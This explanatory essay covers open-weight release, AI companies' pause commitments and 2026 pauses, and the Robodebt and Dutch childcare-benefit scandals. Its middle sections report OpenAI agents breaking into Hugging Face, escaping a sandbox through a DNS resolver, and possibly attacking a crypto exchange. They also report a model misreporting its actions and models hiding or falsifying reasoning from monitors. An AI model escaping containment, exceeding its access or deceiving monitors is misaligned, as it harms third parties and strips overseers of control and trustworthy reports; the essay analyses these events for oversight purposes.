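All of these measures can make people careless. A developer who knows that deletions are reversible may approve them without reading, and then do the same with an email that can't be recalled. But a company that makes most actions reversible can have its reviewers read only the few that aren't. A military strike or a car's maneuver at full speed can't be made reversible. In those cases, the options are to prevent the error beforehand, slow the system down or not automate the decision.

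### Releasing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour. A company that keeps them on its own computers can withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, or ban a user who misuses the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy, and the company can't recall or repair that copy or see how it is used. The decision to publish becomes permanent roughly when the first few strangers finish downloading the weights.

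Even limited sharing of a model's weights can be impossible to undo. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone leaked them to the public. Safeguards inside a model don't solve the problem, because anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards with further training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models for less than $200.

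The case for releasing weights is nevertheless good. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. Outside researchers can study its internal workings and repeat a test on exactly the same model, which they can't do if the company keeps changing it. Users can fix a fault in their own copies when the developer has no commercial reason to, and keep a model they depend on after the developer loses interest. Wide availability also prevents a few companies from deciding who may use the technology.

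The relevant risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines and existing models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued this in 2024 and found that research was too limited to measure the extra risk for most kinds of misuse. That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the risks of open weights rather than restricting them. Its recommendation was based on the models and evidence of 2024, and more capable models could justify a different one.

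A company can release a model's weights later but can never take them back, so waiting has value. Suppose publishing the weights would bring $100 million of benefits in the first year, and offering the model only through the company's own service would bring $60 million. Suppose also a 5% chance that the model has an undiscovered ability that would cause $3 billion of harm if the weights were public, which is an expected harm of $150 million. Waiting a year gives up $40 million of benefits, so it is clearly worthwhile if the year is certain to reveal the danger before it causes harm.

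If waiting a year has only a 20% chance of revealing the danger, it avoids $30 million of expected harm and isn't worth it. The break-even chance is about 27%. A delay therefore helps only if the company uses it to look for the danger. That search has to include versions of the model that testers have retrained to remove the safeguards, because some people who download the weights will do the same.

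## Do AI companies keep promises to pause or hold back a model?

Several AI companies have promised in writing to wait before releasing a dangerous model. They make these promises in frontier safety policies, which are a company's own rules about what safeguards it must have before going further with a model that has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December.

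### A rule that the company writes and judges

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. OpenAI tests its models for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as killing or seriously injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could be dangerous even inside the laboratory, so it needs safeguards during development too. A model would reach that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

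OpenAI therefore sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and writes the standard that would end a halt. There are practical reasons for this. Only the company has the unreleased model, and when these policies began, no regulator had the staff or the tests to judge one. A company can also revise its own rule quickly as models change. But OpenAI loses money if it rules against itself, and a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" leaves it a lot of room to avoid doing so. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

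### Why a firm might not pause alone

Competition gives a company a reason to break even a clear promise. Suppose two firms have each built a risky model and must choose whether to pause. Each pair of numbers gives firm A's payoff first and firm B's second, in invented units.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each firm prefers both pausing to both continuing. But A gains 1 by continuing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. B is in the same position, so both continue. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

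Verification alone wouldn't help here, because A does best by continuing even when it is certain that B has stopped. Verification would help if continuing alone were worth less, say 2 instead of 4, because the firm's own model might cause a disaster that hurts the firm too. Each firm would then want to pause if the other did, and A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to. Inspectors who could confirm B's pause would therefore give A enough reason to pause.

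It is hard to tell which of these games the AI companies are playing. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown. That fits the second game, but a firm in the first game would also call for one, because it gains when its rival stops.

Repeated dealings can sustain an agreement even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the firms choose again every month, and a firm that catches the other cheating never pauses again. The cheat gains 1 a month until its rival notices and then loses 2 a month. If d is the chance that the race lasts another month, and the rival takes k months to notice, keeping the agreement pays when

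d^k ≥ 1/3

If the rival notices a breach within a month, d need only be 33%, but if it takes six months, d must be at least 83%. Faster verification therefore makes the agreement easier to sustain. The agreement is harder to sustain when firms believe one of them will soon win the race permanently, which may be just when the models are becoming most dangerous.

An outside authority can change the result by penalizing firms that continue. If the expected penalty is more than 1, pausing is better whatever the other firm does. A regulator that catches half of all violations would therefore need a fine above 2. Governments have some power of this kind. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

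The real race has more than two firms, some of them in China, and a firm can slow down without pausing completely. The payoff of 0 for pausing alone is also an assumption, since a firm that pauses might keep worried staff or avoid a lawsuit.

### Promises with an exit

In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI argues that its own safeguards prevent less harm once a rival's unprotected system is available. It promised to confirm that a rival had released such a model, announce any adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

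The clause resembles the retaliation that keeps players to an agreement in a repeated game. But many companies are building capable models, so it may be easy for OpenAI to meet a standard of being more protective than the least careful of them. OpenAI also judges both the rival's safeguards and its own.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe". Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports a similar remark by the company, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating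 the wider deliberation that is missing.

This argument describes the bottom-left and top-right cells of the payoff table, and it is a serious one if rivals really would carry on. But it is in tension with Anthropic's founding theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If that works for other practices, it might work for pausing. The best reply is that a rival gains directly from Anthropic's pause, so it has more reason to exploit the pause than to copy it.

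California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit that law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The California law still lets a company change its policy if it publishes the new version with a justification. Such a law makes it harder to break a promise quietly, but a company can still withdraw one openly, as Anthropic did.

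On 18 November 2026 the non-profit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some signers are safety researchers and others want AI to develop faster, so they may agree that Anthropic is inconsistent but disagree about what it should do instead. Anthropic did withdraw the promise, but that doesn't establish how safe its models or practices are compared with its rivals'.

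*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticizes self-regulation in general. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Amodei has since proposed a law that, if passed, would supply the missing penalty by letting the government block dangerous releases and training runs.

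### OpenAI's first pause in training

In some ways, the companies behaved better in 2026 than they had promised. OpenAI paused part of its training in late July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then allowed this work to resume case by case. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other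 research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out idle time and delayed products, which may have cost far more.

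Outsiders had little chance to check OpenAI's two-week pause, because the company announced it on 18 August, after it had ended. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved in July, and the security company CrowdStrike advised on the incident, but OpenAI didn't describe any outside check on which training runs had stopped.

It is hard to establish whether OpenAI followed its own framework, partly because the answer depends on how one reads it. The framework calls for a halt to development when a model reaches the Critical level, yet some training and testing of Astra was under way 11 days after the announcement. OpenAI could answer that it had only failed to rule out that Astra was Critical, or that the framework lets work resume once the company has specified suitable safeguards. It had imposed its strictest security requirements on Astra,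 but did not say whether these were the safeguards the framework requires for a Critical model. The company also announced that it would revise the framework.

Anthropic had come to the opposite conclusion four days earlier. It said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other companies' systems during testing, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. The different decisions may be justified, since the companies' incidents and safeguards differed, but each company judged its own case. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) that laboratories often run unreleased models without the safeguards they use in public, so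 the safety tests they publish may not reflect how they use the models.

The pause is also evidence against the assumption that a firm only loses by stopping alone. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the company would have lost even more researchers without the pause. If a pause keeps people whom a rival would otherwise hire, the firm loses less by pausing than the payoff table shows.

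### A second escape and a second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI model found another way out of its restricted environment. It was working on an information-search task without internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the model used this service to send queries to a public chatbot.

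OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the alert was severe enough for OpenAI's new 30-minute limit to apply, staff missed that limit by about two hours. If it wasn't, OpenAI probably rated the alert too leniently for a model that had escaped its test environment.

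This time OpenAI stopped more. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for self-improving AI, said the company had stopped all inference for its most capable models, meaning it wasn't running them at all. OpenAI said it would keep training paused until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it. It didn't publish the cost, and it would decide for itself when it had met both conditions.

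Sending questions to a chatbot is minor compared with breaking into another company, so the pause suggests that OpenAI had become much more willing to act than it was in June, when on-call staff let a suspicious run continue. But the August safeguards failed within five weeks, so the first pause looks too short or too narrow. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

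Outsiders could see a little more this time because the agents left traces on other people's systems. The research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn reports that OpenAI hadn't replied to questions about it. Outsiders can learn from such traces that an agent misbehaved, but they can't confirm that a company has stopped training, because a run that stays inside the company leaves no traces outside it.

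### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

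This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI has kept a safety promise. After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it blocked GPT-6.1 Astra partly for deception. It acted on concerns that researchers raised in internal testing, which it hadn't done when testers thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. But this decision was easier because test results showed that Astra had become worse, so managers didn't have to choose between testers' intuition and favourable numbers, as they did with GPT-4o.

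OpenAI lost whatever the new model would have earned before a replacement was ready. Part of that loss was probably unavoidable, because customers who let an agent into their files and accounts don't want one that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. The decision covered one version, and OpenAI said it would focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

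Several academics welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" but said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also noted that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell how strict the standard was or how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of it.

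### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement.

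Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. He said the company would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

Nine months after Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if other companies didn't, it held back a model on its own. Its policy didn't require the delay, which makes it better evidence of the company's intentions than a pause forced by an accident. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic will do next time, because the company can shorten or skip a voluntary delay without breaking its word. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He does say that Anthropic would stop, even alone, if it came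 to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but that commitment depends on a change in the company's own opinion.

Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators based at the company. Under Amodei's proposal, they would have roughly the same access as an employee, which should be enough to see whether a large training run has started. So far the public has only his account. The delay lasts until January, so nobody can yet say whether Anthropic will keep to it.

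Amodei describes a six-week delay as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low largely because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping research, so its staff can keep finding better methods during the six weeks and use them when the run begins.

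Both descriptions could be right, because a product can be released six weeks late while the research behind it is delayed by only days. In that case, Anthropic gave up less of its technical lead than "six weeks" suggests.

The forecast comes from a model of AI progress, not from observation, and it estimates only when dangerous capabilities will arrive. It doesn't include the benefits of what Anthropic does with the extra time. If better security prevents someone from stealing the weights, the delay could be worth far more than three days, because nobody can recall stolen weights. The forecast also leaves out any effect on rivals, who might copy the delay or use it to catch up.

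Judging by the same group's figures, Anthropic could slow progress more by restricting how it uses new models. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the median forecast for full automation of AI research would be about two weeks later, and the forecast for automation of nearly all white-collar work would be about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland and his colleagues want much more, beginning with a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. They expect it to take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than America's lead over China, so in their view no company can gain enough time alone.

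### What the staff are worried about

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

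OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its delays in pretraining and said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

Two dozen sources can show that the worry is widespread enough to cause serious arguments, but not what share of several thousand employees have it. People who are alarmed may also be more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, both companies responded by describing their precautions and did not deny that the models were hard to control.

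One proposal under discussion at both companies is to keep future frontier models for internal use and give the public only limited access through particular products. That would prevent customers from misusing the models directly, but Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. A company could also keep using its best internal models to build better ones, so it could hold back every release without slowing development. Customers and independent researchers could not test those models, and would depend on what the company and its employees chose, or were free, to tell them.

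## Why did public agencies keep using automated systems after being warned?

Agencies in Australia and the Netherlands kept using automated systems against people on benefits for years after their own legal advisers had warned them. They did so even though a public agency should find correction easier than an AI company does, since it has no competitors and a court or parliament can order it to stop.

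The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, was simple automation with no machine learning, only a division and a comparison that anyone could do on paper. It still bears on AI because the government used software to make claims against hundreds of thousands of people while government lawyers, a tribunal, an ombudsman and the courts were all in a position to correct it. The case is more informative because the scheme was so simple. Nobody could blame an opaque model, and people found and explained the fault early, so the failure must lie in the later steps of the correction pathway.

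### How averaging created false debts

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The Department of Human Services paid benefits according to what people earned each fortnight, but its software divided each person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the earnings they had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they hadn't under-reported, and demanded money back if they didn't.

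Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. She correctly reports earning nothing in those 13 fortnights. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the rules cut benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (invented figures), the software uses that average to calculate that she was overpaid A$450 each fortnight. She gets a bill for 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

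Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits have casual or occasional work. Staff had sometimes averaged incomes as a last resort, but Robodebt made it the automatic default, which allowed a much larger operation. The Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt noted, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, that staff had already reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year in question and had probably found most of the overpayments. The new proposal projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion.

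### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in 2014, before the scheme existed. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that using averaged income to calculate benefits might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a brief to the minister, Scott Morrison, said the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal sent to a cabinet committee the next month mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Social Services officials by telling them the scheme wouldn't involve averaging.

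The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and then expanded. Bill Shorten says in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that from 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the department several times in 2017. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department didn't appeal his decisions or similar ones that followed.

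If Human Services had appealed a loss, the case would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the decision would have become public. From there it could have reached the Federal Court, whose ruling would have bound the department. By accepting each loss, the department gave up one person's debt and kept using the method on everyone else. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

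Press criticism grew at the end of 2016, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Human Services paused the system to make improvements. When the Ombudsman asked Social Services for its legal advice, the department sent the 2014 advice and a new opinion from 2017. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The department said the 2014 advice concerned an earlier plan that officials had since revised. The Royal Commission found that this was false, and that officials deliberately withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have revealed it.

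In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt was operating within the law, and the scheme resumed. This was probably worse for the people receiving bills than no inquiry, because the department could now answer legal objections by citing an independent watchdog.

Two later documents never reached a final version. The consultancy PwC had largely finished a report on the scheme's problems by mid-2017, but Human Services paid the rest of the fee without receiving the report. The Royal Commission found that the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, had told PwC not to deliver it so that the Ombudsman would not learn the scheme was unlawful. The evidence for this is weaker than for the deception of the Ombudsman, since PwC later searched its files for the anti-corruption investigators and produced no record of the instruction. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services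 draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

Court cases ended the scheme. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department reduced it to zero, which left the judges little to decide. Deanna Amato then brought another case. In September the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that aspects of averaging broke social security law. In November, almost five years after the first advice, the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

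### Repayment and accountability in Australia

Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the other debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that a bill would exempt payments to about 125,000 people from tax and income tests. Without the exemption, the payments could reduce some recipients' benefits.

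Holding individuals responsible took longer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter. A separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, including creating a culture that kept people from raising problems properly.

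In April 2024, the anti-corruption commission decided to take no action on the six referrals. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the commission had to reconsider. In 2026 it found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, as had Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services who had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corruption. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court couldn't use key admissions they had made to investigators.

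### What the Dutch risk model did

Machine learning contributed to the harm in the Dutch case, but the rules around it did more damage. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. In 2013 the public learned that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect other benefits, and the authority began checking many more applications before paying.

The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented injustice") is the report of an inquiry by the lower house of the Dutch parliament. It explains that the authority selected suspicious applications with a model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect ones. The model used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority found that this use of nationality was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

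Officials then checked the selected applications and could ask for more documents. But even a model that only decides whom to check can lead to very unequal treatment. Suppose 5% of citizens and 5% of non-citizens make a mistake on their forms, and the model selects 2% of citizens and 10% of non-citizens for checking. Officials will then catch mistakes by one citizen in 1,000 and one non-citizen in 200. Non-citizens are five times as likely to face consequences for a mistake, although both groups make mistakes equally often.

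Those consequences could be ruinous. If a signature was missing, or parents hadn't paid their full contribution, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and underpaid the childminder by €200 could owe the full €10,000. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest benefits, so they generally faced the largest bills.

The law didn't explicitly require this all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the state's lawyer advised the authority to assess each case individually and thought a proportionate award was possible, though he said a case could also be argued for the strict approach. The authority chose the strict approach, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it until October 2019.

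The authority also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents who used a childcare provider it suspected, before investigating each parent. Officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed, without any figures, that 80% of the parents were at fault. Even if they had been right, one family in five would have lost its benefit despite not being at fault.

Between 2012 and 2019 the authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied them a repayment plan they could afford. The government later examined a sample of these labels and judged 94% of them unjustified by current standards. A 2016 memo proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, without any check, so that staff could quickly clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The inquiry couldn't establish what became of the proposal.

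### The memo that the Dutch inquiries didn't receive

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, who coordinated legal and technical advice in the authority's benefits department, examined the CAF 11 case, in which the authority had stopped the benefits of hundreds of families. The Council of State had just ruled in favour of one of the parents. Palmen wrote a memo advising managers to compensate the families.

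PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned, reports that managers discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March and set up a group to negotiate with a lawyer for some of the parents. But the authority insisted that parents first produce documents to prove their claims. The lawyer objected that this demand had caused many of the problems, and the talks broke down in June. In August the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation, but the state secretary responsible for the tax authority agreed only to let parents apply for it individually.

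The memo was undated and unsigned, and nobody filed it with the management team's papers. It resurfaced within the ministry in June 2019, when an employee asked a colleague not to circulate it further or save it in the document system. The employee later said this was to avoid confusing efforts to reconstruct who had received it. Staff drafted a briefing sheet that mentioned the memo, then replaced the sheet with one on another subject. PwC found no clear explanation for the change.

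In 2020 Palmen sent the memo to the official who was collecting documents for the parliamentary inquiry. The official didn't pass it on, because the inquiry had asked for papers that had reached the deputy director-general or above. The memo came out in October only because members of parliament spotted a reference to it in the archived draft of the briefing sheet.

Renske Leijten, who served on the inquiry, told the Tweede Kamer that a cover-up had almost succeeded. PwC's findings neither confirm this nor rule it out. PwC found no evidence that the finance minister, the state secretary or the ministry's two top officials had received the memo, but it didn't judge anyone's conduct, and one former manager refused to be interviewed. Interviewees said the memo no longer mattered by June 2019 because the Ombudsman and the Council of State had already made its main points public. That is a fair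 point about the faults themselves, but the inquiry was investigating who had known about them, and the memo was still relevant to that.

Acting on the memo in 2017 would probably have helped many families. The state secretary agreed in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (2022) that it could have prevented much misery.

### The cabinet's resignation and slow compensation

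The parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government.

Of the 287 parents in the CAF 11 case, 280 had received compensation by 24 December 2019, 33 months after Palmen's memo. The problem was far larger than that case. The government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and by 2025 about 69,000 people had applied and officials had recognised roughly 40,000. Many were still waiting for the state to assess losses not covered by the fixed sum, such as losing a home or a job. In December 2024, Palmen became the state secretary responsible for the compensation.

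### What kept the two schemes going

Both governments had counted on the money before they knew whether people owed it. Australia's 2015 budget included Robodebt's savings. The Dutch benefits department received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recover the same amount every year by paying out less, and its managers worked to that target until 2019. Giving up money from false debts, like giving up Meta's income from scam advertisements, costs society nothing but leaves a gap in the organization's budget. One Dutch witness told the inquiry that an agency gains its own interest in finding fraud if it must cover a missed target from its other funds.

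The burden of proof then made the results look better than they were. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people, 200 of whom it overpaid. If a quarter of the other 800 can't find their old payslips or never open the letter, the agency will record 400 debts and count them all as successes, even though half are false. Robodebt reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find records five or more years old.

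Both agencies also treated complaints one by one. Human Services could keep losing tribunal cases without changing its method, and giving up a few thousand dollars each time was far cheaper than risking a judgment that affected A$1.76 billion of claims. Dutch ministers heard about huge repayment demands in 2013 and 2014 but connected them with particular childcare providers, and they saw CAF 11 as an isolated case until 2019. The Dutch authority was willing to compensate parents only individually, even though it had punished them as a group.

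Unfinished or unfiled advice made it easier for agencies to keep using their systems. A draft legal opinion doesn't count as the department's official view, so officials who received one could say that the question was still open. A memo outside the archive is hard for the next minister or investigator to find. Lawyers can have innocent reasons for sending a draft, since they may have misunderstood the facts. But a department has a strong reason to get a final answer quickly when a draft says its programme is illegal. Social Services instead left the Clayton Utz draft unfinished for more than a year while the bills kept going out.

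### Incompetence, bad law or self-protection

These agencies may have kept using the systems because they were confused or because the law gave them no choice. A clear explanation should have led them to stop if they were confused, and they should have asked for a different law if the existing one required them to continue.

Bad law can't explain Robodebt, because the law forbade what the department was doing, but it partly explains the Dutch case. In 2005 the Dutch government rejected advice to include a hardship clause, arguing that exceptions would disrupt a department that had to work like a machine. After the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing approach, officials could hardly abandon it. But the tax authority had chosen that approach and defended it in court, and ministers could have proposed a change in the law at any time, though nobody ever gave them a concrete proposal.

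There is good evidence of incompetence in both countries. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that some of the officials who designed Robodebt honestly believed the scheme used averaging much as staff always had. It blamed "profound ignorance of social security law", an unrealistic timetable and a manager who put unreasonable pressure on staff. It cleared Morrison because he had relied on his department's assurance that no new law was necessary. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio that year. Dutch ministers complained that a layer of officials kept bad news from reaching them.

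Murphy wrote in 2021, before the Royal Commission had heard any evidence, that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. That advice fits how Robodebt began better than why it continued. Wilson's case shows how a mistake can lead to self-protection. In 2015 she accepted assurances that the scheme wouldn't use averaging, and she didn't check them. She later found out that it did. By the time the Ombudsman asked, an honest answer would have exposed her own failure as well as the scheme's.

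Only two people were found corrupt under a legal test of whether a particular person was dishonest, but an institution can protect itself without anyone being corrupt. Accepting a tribunal's ruling, leaving a draft unfinished and reading an inquiry's request narrowly are each defensible, but together they can keep an unlawful scheme running for years. This argument could make any slow or muddled agency look self-protective. One way to tell the difference is to check whom the mistakes benefit, since a merely muddled agency should sometimes embarrass itself by releasing a damaging document too early. In these cases the mistakes mostly favoured the agency, although inquiries that look for harm to the public tend to find mistakes of that kind.

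The Dutch inquiry provides more direct evidence. It found that in several cases the government had withheld or delayed information because of the legal or political outcome it wanted. It also listed fear of financial, legal and publicity consequences among the reasons parents waited so long for help. Ministers worried that paying the CAF 11 parents would set a precedent, though the cost of paying those parents was not an obstacle. A precedent is a reason to delay only if many other people may have the same claim.

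In 2024, Australia began suspending some of its most severe automated welfare penalties because of IT errors and failures to apply social security policy. Human Services did less than that for most of the time Robodebt ran. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the employment department planned to resume the penalties in late October, with software changes and better staff training. Welfare advocates object that the government hasn't shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions, so outsiders can't yet check the repair that the department is asking people on benefits to trust.

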